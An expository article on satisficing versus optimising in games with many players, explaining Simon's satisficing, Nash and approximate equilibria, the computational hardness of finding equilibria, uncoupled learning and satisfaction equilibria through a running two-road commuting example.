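# Satisficing and optimising in games with many players

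## What does it mean to satisfice in a game?

Satisficing is accepting an option that meets a standard, without requiring it to be the best. The American political scientist Herbert Simon introduced the word in the 1950s to describe how people and firms choose when they know too little, or can compute too little, to find the best option. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, mostly assume that every participant optimises, choosing an option at least as good as any other available, given what the others do. A smaller group of theorists has built games around participants who satisfice. These models are of most interest where optimising looks hardest, because there are very many participants or they know little about their situation.

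### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

The players in a game may be people, firms or machines. Each player has a set of actions, and a list with one action for each player is called an action profile. Every profile gives each player a payoff, a number that measures how well that player does. Each player controls only their own action, but their payoff depends on everyone's actions.

Suppose 100 drivers commute each morning from the same suburb to the same city centre, and each chooses between two roads. If x drivers use a road, the trip takes 10 + 0.3x minutes on road A and 15 + 0.2x minutes on road B. Road A is quicker when both are empty, but it slows down faster as it fills. Every driver wants a short trip, so each driver's payoff is the negative of their travel time.

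A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff against the others' current actions. If 70 drivers take road A, the trip there lasts 31 minutes, while the 30 drivers on road B need only 21. Road B is then the best response for everybody. In a Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash defined in 1950, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices. On the two roads, this requires equal travel times, because otherwise drivers on the slower road would do better to switch. With x drivers on road A, the trip takes 10 + 0.3x minutes on A and 15 + 0.2(100 − x) minutes on B. These times are equal when x = 50, so the drivers split evenly and everyone travels for 25 minutes. This calculation ignores a single driver's effect on the times, but including it would not change the result, because a driver who moved from A to B would slow road B by 0.2 minutes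 and arrive slightly later than before.

An equilibrium need not be the best outcome for the group. If 45 drivers take A and 55 take B, the trip takes 23.5 minutes on A and 26 on B, and the average falls just below 25. But each driver on B would save time by switching to A, so the arrangement would not last.

The even split is a pure Nash equilibrium, since nobody randomises. In a mixed equilibrium players may choose at random, but they are still optimising, because the probabilities are such that none of them could do better on average by choosing differently. If every driver tosses a fair coin each morning, the expected times on the two roads are equal (again ignoring one driver's own effect) and no driver has a reason to stop tossing. Some games have only mixed equilibria. Suppose two people each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever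 they show, the loser would have won by turning the coin over, so there is no pure equilibrium. The only equilibrium is for each player to show heads with probability one half.

Game theorists also use a looser notion, the ε-equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing only their own action. With 51 drivers on A and 49 on B, the times are 25.3 and 24.8 minutes. This is an ε-equilibrium for an ε of half a minute, but not a Nash equilibrium.

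So far the drivers know the game. Under incomplete information, players do not know some part of it, such as the others' payoffs or even their own payoff function. For example, a driver who has never seen the formula for road B and remembers only how long yesterday's trip took cannot work out a best response, but can still tell whether the trip was short enough.

### Simon's argument

Simon (1978) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, that he came to the problem by studying the running of public recreation in Milwaukee in 1934–35. The heads of the two agencies responsible seemed to agree about the programme's aims, but they quarrelled continually over how to divide playground spending between upkeep and supervising play. According to economics textbooks, they should have shifted money until the last dollar brought the same return in both uses.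 Simon concluded that they did not do so because they were unable to. Nobody had a measure of what either kind of spending produced, and one manager saw a playground as a green space in a grey city while the other saw it as a place for children to play under adult guidance.

Simon made such observations the theme of his book *Administrative Behavior* (1947). He wrote that actual choice falls short of full rationality because people know only fragments of the consequences, poorly anticipate how much they will value them, and think of very few of the possible actions. *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing” (1933‐1947)* (Brown, 2004) traces the concept of satisficing to this book. The word does not appear in the first edition, and Simon later conceded that he had treated limited rationality there largely as a residual category for whatever fell short of omniscience.

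A positive account followed in 1955 with Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Simon began by noting that a classical chooser must be able to specify every possible outcome, attach a payoff to each, rank the payoffs consistently and, in the probabilistic version, know how likely each outcome is. He knew of no evidence that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity. His evidence for the alternative was also thin. He called it casual empiricism and did not try to establish how often people choose in the way he described.

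In Simon's account, a chooser sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, which takes much less knowledge than ranking them all. The chooser then examines actions one at a time, gathers information only where a satisfactory outcome seems attainable, and takes the first action found to be satisfactory. Somebody selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable. If offers arrive one at a time and the seller must answer each before hearing the next, the seller accepts the first offer of at least $15,000. The objection that any sane seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000 is weak here, because the seller never gets to choose between the two offers.

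The line can also move. Simon took from psychology the idea of an aspiration level, a threshold that moves with experience. It rises when satisfactory options turn up easily and falls when they do not, and the fall matters for the logic of the model, since a search with too high a standard might otherwise never end. A seller who knows little about the market can start with a high price, watch the offers and come down. (One who knew the probabilities of all future offers could compute the best price to hold out for, and satisficing would then be optimal search.)

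Simon tried the method on two positions from the middle of a chess game to gauge how much work it saved. Sixteen further moves, eight by each side, allow roughly 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking for a clearly won position instead of the best move, he cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100. Two positions are a small sample, and as Simon pointed out, the saving depends on a chess player being able to recognise a good share of the won positions as won.

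The word "satisfice" appeared in 1956, in Simon's *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*. Simon wrote that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not in general optimise; they look for a path that meets all their needs at some specified level. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) described the satisficer as a person who accepts good enough alternatives "not because less is preferred to more but because there is no choice".

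### Why a game differs from a solitary choice

An offer of $16,000 is above the house seller's minimum whatever anyone else does, but whether a road is fast enough for a driver can depend on the other drivers. Simon wrote his 1955 model so that it could be applied to the payoff table of a game, where each row is one of the player's actions and the cells in that row are the action's possible outcomes. His rule is to find an action whose every possible outcome is satisfactory. If all 100 drivers took road A, the trip would take 40 minutes, and if all of them took road B, it would take 35. A driver who is content with 35 minutes can therefore take road B whatever the others do. A driver with a limit of 27 minutes has no such guarantee. Either road may be good enough on a given morning, depending on which roads the other 99 drivers take.

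Those people may be searching as well. Suppose every driver is satisfied with a trip of at most 27 minutes, and 70 of them start on road A, where the trip takes 31. The other 30 take road B, which takes 21 minutes, so they have no reason to move. If all 70 switch the next morning, road B carries everybody and takes 35 minutes, so the original 30 are now dissatisfied too. If all 100 then move to road A, the trip takes 40 minutes, and they can keep switching back and forth forever. If only one dissatisfied driver switches each morning, however, everybody is satisfied after fourteen switches, with 56 drivers on road A taking 26.8 minutes and 44 on road B taking 23.8. The two cases differ only in how many drivers switch at once. The final outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, because each of the 56 drivers on road A could still save about three minutes by switching.

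In Simon's example of a house seller, turning down one offer does not alter the next. His 1955 paper comes closest to a game among satisficers in a passage on group decisions, which counts an outcome as satisfactory if every member gets at least some minimum. A group can choose such an outcome together, but a player in a game chooses only their own action, not the whole profile of actions. Simon did think that the classical theory was weakest where people try to outguess one another. In his view, game theory had clarified such situations enormously, but it did not describe how people behave in them, and in most cases it gave no advice that people or computers could follow.

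### Three ways to relax optimality

An outcome is satisfactory in Simon's sense if it gives the player at least a fixed payoff that the player requires, called the threshold. If u(a) is the player's payoff at profile a and t is the threshold, the player is content whenever u(a) ≥ t, regardless of the payoffs other actions would have given.

Satisficing can also be defined by ranking the player's own actions. In *Satisficing Equilibrium*, Pradelski and Tarbush (2026) define the rank of the chosen action as one plus the number of actions that would have done strictly better against what the others are doing. The player is content if this rank is at most k. Setting k = 1 for every player gives the pure Nash equilibrium. With k = 2, a player is also content with a second-best action.

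A player is content if their payoff u(a) is at most ε below the highest payoff available against the others' current actions. The tolerated loss ε is measured in units of payoff, as in the definition of an ε-equilibrium.

A driver can meet one of these conditions and fail another. If 60 drivers take road A and 40 take road B, the trips take 28 and 23 minutes. Everybody is satisfied with a threshold of 30 minutes, but with a tolerated loss of one minute the drivers on road A are dissatisfied, because they are losing five. At the Nash split of 50 and 50, no driver is losing anything, yet all 100 are dissatisfied if the threshold is 20 minutes. No other split would satisfy all of them, since at most 33 drivers can cross road A in 20 minutes and at most 25 can cross road B.

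With only two roads and k = 2, the rank rule excludes nothing. If we add a road C that always takes an hour, the rule excludes C but permits the other two, whether the second-best road takes five minutes longer than the best or one second longer. Pradelski and Tarbush accept this deliberately. They use only the order of a player's preferences, and they suggest that ε-equilibrium may be the more relevant notion where strength of preference matters.

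For someone choosing alone, setting a threshold is equivalent to tolerating a fixed loss relative to the best option. If the best route takes 20 minutes, a limit of 22 minutes allows a loss of two. In a game, the best available payoff depends on what the other players do, so the same threshold can correspond to different losses. A limit of 27 minutes allows a loss of two minutes when the roads are evenly split, but four minutes when 60 drivers are on road A.

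The conditions also differ in what a player must know to check them. A driver with a threshold only has to time the trip. To check a rank or a loss, the driver must also know how long the trip would have taken on the other roads. But as Pradelski and Tarbush point out, players can satisfy the rank condition without checking it. A driver who tries three of five routes and keeps the best is using one of the top three, because at most two untried routes can be better. The driver may even believe that the chosen route is the best of all.

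### Error, description and advice

Satisficing is different from making occasional mistakes, such as misreading a road sign one morning in ten. Economists often model such mistakes with a quantal response equilibrium, in which players' choices are noisy but better actions are more likely. In its usual form, every action has some chance of being chosen, however bad it is. A satisficing condition instead specifies which actions are acceptable, without assigning probabilities to any of them. The resulting behaviour also differs. A satisficer with a fixed threshold can take the second-best road every day for years, while a driver who misreads signs keeps straying from a good road.

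It also matters whether a satisficing model describes how people choose or recommends how they should choose. In 1955 Simon hoped his model would do both. The descriptive claim drew the stronger opposition. Milton Friedman, the best-known defender of the optimising assumption, held that the gap between satisfactory and best is too small to matter, while Simon thought it mattered a great deal. In his Nobel lecture, Simon teased economists for insisting that businessmen maximise while asking only that their own theories be good enough.

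When satisficing is offered as advice, the alternative is to simplify a problem until its optimum can be computed. A satisficing planner instead keeps the problem realistic and looks for a solution that is good enough. Simon had himself used the simplifying approach in joint work on how a factory should smooth its production when demand fluctuates. He and his colleagues assumed that all costs were quadratic, which made the optimal rule easy to compute. The rule was optimal only for a factory with such costs, and at best satisfactory for a real one. Simon thought neither approach was better in general.

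Evidence about how people behave can show that the description is wrong, but not that the advice is bad. Judging the advice requires comparing results, which in a game depend on how many players follow it. "Switch roads if your trip took more than 27 minutes" is good advice for one of the 70 drivers on the crowded road, but if all 70 follow it on the same evening, they cause the 35-minute jam on road B.

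## What does optimal play demand when players are many or poorly informed?

To pick the faster of two roads, a driver must predict what 99 other people will do, who may be working on the same problem. Economists and computer scientists have worked out in some detail what players must know, and how much they must compute, to reach an equilibrium. They have also found large classes of games in which these demands are modest.

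### The size of the game

The most direct way to describe a game is with a table listing every player's payoff at every action profile. If n players have m actions each, there are mⁿ profiles and the table holds n·mⁿ numbers. When each player has two actions, the table holds eight numbers for two players and 20,971,520 for twenty. The table for the 100 drivers would hold about 10³² numbers.

Nobody needs such a table for the drivers, because two short formulas describe both roads. Many large games have similarly compact descriptions. In a graphical game, each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of a few neighbours. If each of the twenty players has two actions and three neighbours, 16 numbers per player are enough, or 320 in all. A player who already knows what everybody else is doing needs only one payoff for each of their own actions. The size of the table therefore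 matters less to a player who can find out what the others are doing.

### What the players must know

Suppose a driver does not know how much other drivers value their time. The others' choices depend on what they believe about this driver and about one another, so the driver has to form beliefs about their beliefs, then beliefs about those, and so on. The economist John Harsanyi avoided this regress in three papers published in 1967–68. He defined a player's "type" as everything the player privately knows, including payoffs and beliefs, and assumed that chance draws all the types from one probability distribution, the common prior, which every player knows. Players learn their own type, use the prior to infer how likely the others' types are, and choose the action with the highest expected payoff.

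For example, suppose that each driver has a 30 per cent chance of having to drop a child at a school on road B, and so must take that road. The two roads still take equally long on average only if 50 drivers use road A, and all 50 must come from the 70 or so who are free to choose. In equilibrium, each of those drivers therefore takes road A with probability 5/7. If only 10 per cent of drivers had a school run, the probability would be 5/9. A driver who does not know how common school runs are cannot calculate the equilibrium probability. Harsanyi's model allows players to be ignorant of each other's payoffs, but it assumes that they all know the odds.

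Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger asked in 1995 what players would have to know for their choices to form an equilibrium. For a pure equilibrium, it is enough that all players know their own payoffs, know what the others are choosing and choose a best response. Their choices are then a Nash equilibrium by definition. They need not know anybody else's payoffs, or even that the others are rational. But 100 drivers who leave home at the same time would find it hard to know what the others are choosing.

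Justifying a mixed equilibrium takes stronger assumptions about what players know. Aumann and Brandenburger read a player's mixed strategy as the others' belief about what that player will do, so nobody has to toss a coin. With two players, it is enough that both know each other's payoffs, rationality and beliefs. With three or more, two players could hold different beliefs about a third, and then no single mixed strategy would describe the third player. To exclude this, Aumann and Brandenburger assume a common prior and common knowledge of the beliefs, which means that everybody knows them, everybody knows that everybody knows them, and so on. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Drivers who toss coins out of habit can be in equilibrium without knowing anything about one another, but then something else must explain how they got there.

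### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if players may randomise. His proof relies on L. E. J. Brouwer's theorem that any continuous map from a cube into itself leaves at least one point where it was. The theorem guarantees that such a point exists but gives no quick way to find it.

Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. When they know of no efficient method for a problem, they often show that it is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would also give efficient methods for thousands of other hard problems. NP-hardness does not suit the search for an equilibrium, because much of the difficulty of NP-hard problems comes from the possibility that no solution exists, and an equilibrium always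 exists here. In 1991 Christos Papadimitriou therefore defined a separate class of problems, called PPAD.

Suppose a building has 2¹⁰⁰ rooms, each with at most one door in and one door out, and a person starts in a room that has only a door out. If they keep walking, they must eventually reach a room with no exit, because the number of rooms is finite and no room can be entered from two others. But even at a billion rooms a second, the walk could take longer than the age of the universe. The only aid is a program that computes the next and previous rooms for any given room. PPAD contains all problems that can be translated into a search for such a dead end. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient method for solving it would let us solve every problem in PPAD efficiently. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

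Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even with three players, as Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) proved in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*. They started from Brouwer's problem of finding a point that a continuous map from a cube to itself leaves fixed, and turned it into a game. Three players with two actions each represent a point in the cube, with each player's probability of choosing one of the actions giving one coordinate. Other players work as arithmetic gates, with payoffs that make it a best response to add, multiply or compare their neighbours' probabilities. The game is in equilibrium only when the map leaves the represented point fixed. No player has more than three neighbours, so the game has a compact description, but finding an equilibrium is still hard. They then reduced this game to one with three players, each acting for a large group of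 the original ones.

Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to two players. With Shang-Hua Teng, they also proved that allowing a very small tolerance does not make the problem easy. Finding an ε-equilibrium with ε = 1/r is PPAD-hard in a two-player game where each player has r actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) builds on this theorem.

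These results concern the worst case. The two-road game takes one line of algebra, and the standard algorithm for two-player games, due to Lemke and Howson, appears to be fast in practice. An economist can also reply that equilibrium is a prediction, and that nobody supposes the players compute it. Daskalakis and colleagues answer that "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market". That is a good argument against expecting equilibrium in every game, but it is weaker for a particular market, whose structure may make equilibrium easy to reach.

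### Does a tolerance help?

If exact equilibria are hard to find, players might accept a small loss ε. Some games with three or more players require approximation anyway, because all their equilibria involve irrational probabilities. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, every profile is an ε-equilibrium for ε = 1, so the question is how far below 1 an efficient method can bring ε.

With two players, it is easy to find strategies from which neither can gain more than half the payoff range, on average, by switching. Alice plays a best response to an arbitrary action s of Bob's, and Bob tosses a fair coin between s and b, his best response to Alice's action. Alice is then best responding whenever Bob plays s, and Bob is best responding whenever he plays b. After many refinements of cleverer methods, Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*,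 lowered the guaranteed bound from one half to about 0.3095, which is still nearly a third of the payoff range.

The guaranteed limit on a player's loss gets worse as players are added. For three players, the best limit is about one half. The usual way to add a player is to fix the newcomer's action, find an approximate equilibrium for the others, and then let the newcomer mix the fixed action with a best response. This turns a limit of α into one of 1/(2 − α). Repeating the step from three players upwards gives about 0.89 for ten players and 0.99 for 100. *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier* (Tang, Ding and Fang, 2026) presents a better method for very large numbers of players. With m players, it guarantees a loss of at most 1 − σ/m for any σ below about 1.587, while the older method achieves σ = 1, apart from small corrections. As m grows, both limits approach 1, at which point the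 guarantee is worthless.

Better methods may not change this. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, proved that for every fixed ε below 1, there is a number of players at which no efficient method can find an ε-equilibrium in all games, assuming that PPAD problems are as hard as most specialists believe. The result holds even if any fixed share of the players short of all of them may lose more than ε. The number of players required grows with ε. For ε = 0.9 it must exceed ten, because the simple method of adding players one at a time guarantees a 0.9-equilibrium for ten players.

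The proof starts from a hard game and builds a larger one around it. In the larger game, players submit sequences of proposed solutions to the hard game, and a filter removes the weaker proposals round by round. Only players whose whole sequence survives receive a payoff. Since the filter always removes a fixed share, the average payoff is close to zero whatever the players do. But as long as the proposals do not reveal a solution to the hard game, every player could switch to a sequence that would almost surely survive. So nearly every player has large regret until the players have in effect solved the hard game.

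Aviad Rubinstein showed in 2016 that, under the same assumption, finding an ε-equilibrium takes more than polynomial time even with two players, for some fixed small ε above zero. It need not take exponential time, because Lipton, Markakis and Mehta had found in 2003 that a two-player game with N actions per player always has an ε-equilibrium in which both players use only about (log N)/ε² actions. Trying all the small combinations therefore takes roughly N to the power (log N)/ε². Halving ε makes this exponent about four times as large, and *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) shows that the exponent is close to the best possible as ε shrinks.

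In games with many players and few neighbours, even an approximate equilibrium can be hard to find. If every player has two actions and tosses a fair coin, nobody can gain more than one half by deviating. Deng and colleagues cite a proof that finding a profile that lowers this bound to any fixed ε below one half is PPAD-hard. Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein had also considered profiles in which almost every player can gain only a little by deviating. They showed that finding one is PPAD-hard for small enough tolerances if a conjecture known as PCP for PPAD is true. According to this conjecture, certain PPAD problems stay hard even if a solution may violate a small fixed share of the constraints. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the stronger of the two forms of the conjecture that *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) describes.

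The running-time results of Rubinstein, Golowich, and Deng and colleagues also rely on an assumption called ETH for PPAD, which says that no method can shorten the walk through the rooms to much less than exponential time. A similar but better-known assumption, the exponential time hypothesis for logic puzzles, turned out to be false in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms that slightly beat the supposed limit, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. Deng and colleagues point out that ETH for PPAD already allows for savings of this size, so the new algorithms do not directly contradict it. But it is still unproven, and the failure of the similar assumption is a reason to be less confident in it.

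Tolerating a small loss therefore does not by itself remove the computational difficulty, though it helps much more when the game also has a convenient structure.

### Learning without knowing the others' payoffs

Players may not need to compute an equilibrium if they can reach one by adjusting their play over time. The process is called uncoupled if players use only their own payoffs and the actions they have seen others take. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), a set of lectures by Tim Roughgarden, presents uncoupled adjustment as a natural model of learning, since people seldom know one another's payoffs.

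Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that uncoupled processes, in which players do not know each other's payoffs, do not in general lead to Nash equilibrium. The difficulty is that in a mixed equilibrium of a two-player game, each player's probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs. Suppose the coin-matching game is played for one unit, but the matcher, who wins if the faces match, now wins two units when both coins show heads. The matcher's equilibrium probability of heads stays at one half, while the opponent's must fall from one half to two fifths to keep the matcher indifferent between heads and tails. Yet the opponent's own payoffs are the same as before, and in an uncoupled process the opponent does not know that the matcher's have changed.

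*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) sets out Hart and Mas-Colell's proof, which uses a family of three-player games that each have one equilibrium. The learning process must stay at that equilibrium once it gets there. Slight changes to one player's payoffs move a second player's equilibrium probability through a range of values, while the second player's own payoffs stay fixed. The second player's rule must therefore prescribe no movement anywhere in that range, so it cannot pull the player back after a small push. The same is true of all three players, so their pulls add up to zero, whereas the theorem's definition of stability requires a negative sum.

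The theorem covers smooth, deterministic adjustment in continuous time that depends only on the current profile. Later researchers have tried to get around it by dropping one of these conditions. According to *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023), any given mixed equilibrium can be stabilised by a suitable process with memory, but each such process fails in some other game. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gives two four-player games that have the same payoff matrices and the same equilibrium and differ only in who affects whom. A process in which players anticipate one another's moves can reach the equilibrium in only one of them.

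Knowing one another's payoffs would not always lead players to equilibrium either. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) identifies games in which the long-run behaviour of any dynamics, coupled or not, must include something other than Nash equilibria, even approximate ones. Randomness is more promising. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) lists several uncoupled procedures from earlier work that get close to equilibrium because dissatisfied players experiment at random.

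But random search can be very slow. Players in an uncoupled process can learn about one another's payoffs only by watching one another play, and a player with two actions reveals at most one bit per round. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, proved that for some fixed ε, the number of bits that n such players must exchange to find an ε-equilibrium grows exponentially with n. The number of rounds must therefore grow exponentially too, even if a small share of the players may lose more than ε. This result needs no unproved assumption about PPAD, because it bounds communication rather than computation.

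### Where optimising is easier

All these proofs rely on games built to be difficult. Real games often have features that make optimal play much less demanding, and having many players can itself make it easier. The most familiar easy case is the two-player zero-sum game, in which one player wins what the other loses. Solving it reduces to linear programming, which computers do efficiently.

Traffic is an anonymous game, meaning that players care how many others choose each action but not who they are. Describing such a game with twenty players and two actions takes 800 payoffs instead of almost 21 million, even if all the players have different tastes. An efficient method can find an ε-equilibrium for any fixed number of actions and any fixed ε. ε can even shrink almost as fast as 1/n as the number of players, n, grows. Liu (2026), in *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation*,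 showed that when ε is 1/n, the problem takes more than polynomial time even with three actions, again assuming ETH for PPAD. With 10,000 players, an ε of 1/n is a loss of one ten-thousandth of the payoff range, which few people would care about.

Ehud Kalai's paper "Large Robust Games" (2004) makes a similar argument about what players need to know. Suppose each of the 100 drivers tosses a fair coin to choose a road. On a typical morning, 55 might take road A and 45 road B, so the trip takes 26.5 minutes on A and 24 on B, and the drivers on A wish they had taken B. If there are 10,000 drivers and the roads are proportionally wider, the shares vary much less from day to day, and the typical difference in travel time falls from two and a half minutes to about fifteen seconds. Almost nobody then has a reason to regret the coin toss, even after hearing the traffic report.

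Kalai proved this for a broad class of games. Players draw their types independently, the numbers of types and actions stay fixed as the population grows, and a player's payoff depends on the others only through the proportion of them with each combination of type and action. If small changes in these proportions change payoffs only slightly, then in any equilibrium the chance that somebody could gain more than ε from learning the others' types and choices falls exponentially with the number of players. It therefore matters little whether people move at once or in turn, whether information leaks, or whether they may revise their choices. Having many players largely removes the need to know what the others are doing, which was the strongest of Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions for a pure equilibrium.

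The result has limits. It may not hold when a small change can have a large effect, as when one more car can block a bridge. If the weather influences everybody's plans, their types are not independent and the fluctuations need not cancel. Kalai also assumes that players are already in equilibrium, so they still need the common prior or some other way to reach that point. Babichenko provided one in 2013 for anonymous games with two actions in which no individual has much effect. A suitable version of the process in which players take turns choosing a best response gets close to equilibrium in roughly n log n steps. Mean-field games model the limiting case, in which a single player has no effect on the others.

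Another option is to aim for a different equilibrium. In 1974 Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium, in which players may act on related signals. For example, a navigation service might pick 50 drivers at random each morning and send them to road A, and send the other 50 to road B. Nobody gains by disobeying, since both roads take 25 minutes. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but correlated equilibria are much easier to compute. The unknowns are the probabilities of the action profiles. Each condition is a linear inequality in these probabilities, requiring that a player told to take one action would not gain by switching to another. Twenty players with two actions each give only 40 such conditions, but there are still about a million unknowns, one for each profile. Compact games often allow further shortcuts.

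Players can also learn to play a correlated equilibrium without a navigation service. In a procedure that Hart and Mas-Colell published in 2000, players keep track of regrets such as "how much better would I have done if I had taken road B every time I took road A?" They then switch to an action with a probability proportional to their regret for not having used it. If everybody does this, the long-run frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria. The procedure is uncoupled, because each player's regret depends only on that player's own payoffs and the history of play. It does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because near-zero average regret for everybody only guarantees that the history of play is close to a correlated equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium would also require the players' choices to be independent, and shared experience tends to make them related.

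With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, standard regret-minimising rules bring a player's average regret below 0.05 within 139 rounds, whether there are two players or two million. Babichenko and Rubinstein showed that the time needed to reach a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, can grow exponentially with the number of players. But correlated equilibrium is a weaker prediction than Nash equilibrium. There are usually many more correlated equilibria, some of them worse for everyone, and only the frequencies of play settle down, so players may still be far from a best response in any given round.

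### What satisficing could relax

Players with a fixed threshold need little of the information that optimising requires. Drivers with a limit of 27 minutes need no common prior, no information about other drivers' payoffs and no estimate for the road they did not take. In the two-road game, any split that puts between 40 and 56 drivers on road A satisfies everybody, and a small change in one driver's limit leaves most of these splits acceptable. Hart and Mas-Colell's argument does not apply here because it needs a single equilibrium that moves whenever a player's hidden payoffs change.

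In a k-satisficing equilibrium, each player settles for one of their best k actions. Pradelski and Tarbush note that these players must know one another's actions but not one another's preferences or ways of choosing, which is also true of a pure Nash equilibrium in Aumann and Brandenburger's account. Satisficing players need to know less than players in a mixed equilibrium, which theorists have to fall back on because only about 63 per cent of games have a pure one.

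When players satisfice, the game is just as large and they still depend on one another. Loosening the requirements for a solution does not necessarily make one easy to reach. An ε-equilibrium is a looser requirement than an exact equilibrium, but reaching one can still take exponentially long. With thresholds, there may also be no profile that satisfies everybody, and determining whether one exists can be NP-hard.

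Satisficers are most fairly compared with players who minimise regret, not with players who know everything. Drivers who minimise regret can also learn from their own trip times alone if they sometimes try the other road, although they learn more slowly that way. Their regret guarantee holds in every finite game, while a driver who insists on a trip of 20 minutes or less may search forever. But regret minimisers must keep records and continue to experiment, and a satisfied driver can stop doing both.

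## What is an equilibrium when each player only has a threshold to meet?

Ross and Chaib-draa (2006), in *Satisfaction Equilibrium*, proposed an equilibrium concept for agents who know only their own payoffs. They objected that most equilibrium concepts require agents to know or observe the others' actions and rewards, which is often impossible in practice. In their approach, each agent learns from experience and tries to meet its own standard. The agents in their experiments generally settled on a Pareto-optimal profile, where no agent could do better without another doing worse, but this profile was not always a Nash equilibrium.

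For Ross and Chaib-draa, satisfaction meant reaching a certain payoff. Perlaza, Tembine and colleagues (2011) extended the idea to a more general class of games in *Quality-Of-Service Provisioning in Decentralized Networks*, to describe radio devices that share a frequency band without a central controller. A voice call needs a certain data rate, and the caller hardly notices any increase beyond that.

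### Games in satisfaction form

In a game in satisfaction form, each player i has a set of actions and, in place of payoffs, a rule fᵢ. If the others play a₋ᵢ, then fᵢ(a₋ᵢ) is the set of actions that would satisfy player i. An action profile a is a satisfaction equilibrium if every player is satisfied with their action, that is, if aᵢ ∈ fᵢ(a₋ᵢ) for every i.

When the standard is a fixed threshold tᵢ, the set contains every action with uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ tᵢ. If 45 of the other 99 drivers are on road A, the trip would take 23.8 minutes on A and 26 on B, so both roads are in the set for a driver with a limit of 27 minutes. If 60 of the others are on road A, the trip would take 28.3 minutes on A and 23 on B, so only road B is in that driver's set. For a driver with a limit of 20 minutes, the set is empty in both cases.

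The rule need not come from a payoff. *Bayesian Rationality in Satisfaction Games* (White, Rynkiewicz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a dating game in which each person finds some members of the other group acceptable but does not rank them. fᵢ could instead contain only player i's best responses, and then the satisfaction equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria. The satisfaction form is therefore so flexible that it predicts little about behaviour until somebody specifies the standards.

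### A game with two Nash equilibria

We can always translate a satisfaction game back into payoffs by giving each player 1 when satisfied and 0 otherwise. Perlaza and colleagues use a small example to show that this translation changes something. One player chooses the row and the other the column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
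| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

At Top and Right, both players are satisfied, so this is both a satisfaction equilibrium and a Nash equilibrium. At Bottom and Left, the row player is satisfied. The column player is dissatisfied, but would still get 0 after switching to Right. Neither can gain by moving alone, so this is a second Nash equilibrium. The other two cells are neither type of equilibrium, because in each, one player could become satisfied by switching.

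With these payoffs, every satisfaction equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria leave players dissatisfied even though everybody could be satisfied at once. Perlaza and colleagues conclude that the payoff version does not properly model players who care only about meeting a standard. But real players of this kind could also get stuck at Bottom and Left. The row player is satisfied and, by assumption, doesn't care whether the column player is, and the column player can't become satisfied by changing their own action. The definition of a satisfaction equilibrium excludes this outcome but doesn't explain how the players would leave it.

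### Randomising does not help much

Letting the players randomise gives the coin-matching game a Nash equilibrium, but the game still has no satisfaction equilibrium if each player's standard is to win, because only one of them can win.

The same holds in general under the definition that Perlaza and colleagues use, which requires a player who randomises to be satisfied with certainty. Suppose a mixed profile achieves this for every player. Because the players randomise independently, every combination of the actions they might choose has a positive probability, so each combination must satisfy all of them. Each combination is therefore a pure satisfaction equilibrium, which means that randomising cannot create an equilibrium in a game that has no pure one.

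Perlaza and colleagues therefore define an ε-satisfaction equilibrium, in which every player is satisfied with probability at least 1 − ε. (The ε in an ε-equilibrium is an amount of payoff, not a probability.) If all 100 drivers toss a fair coin each morning, a driver with a limit of 27 minutes is late on about 7 per cent of mornings, so tossing coins is an ε-satisfaction equilibrium for an ε of about 0.07.

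They prove that such an equilibrium exists for some ε below 1 whenever each player has at least one profile that would satisfy them, even if these profiles differ between players. If everyone chooses uniformly at random, each player's favourable profile will sometimes come up. This guarantee is weak. With two players and 32 actions each, each player is guaranteed satisfaction only one time in 1,024. In the coin-matching game, no strategies can bring ε below one half, because the two players' chances of winning always add up to one.

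### Choosing the least effort

A game often has many satisfaction equilibria, and some are wasteful. Two people in a noisy room can both be heard if they speak up, but they may be heard just as well if both speak more quietly. Perlaza and colleagues define an efficient satisfaction equilibrium as one where each player uses the action that satisfies them with the least effort, given what the others do. The effort depends only on the player's own action, as with the power a transmitter draws from its battery.

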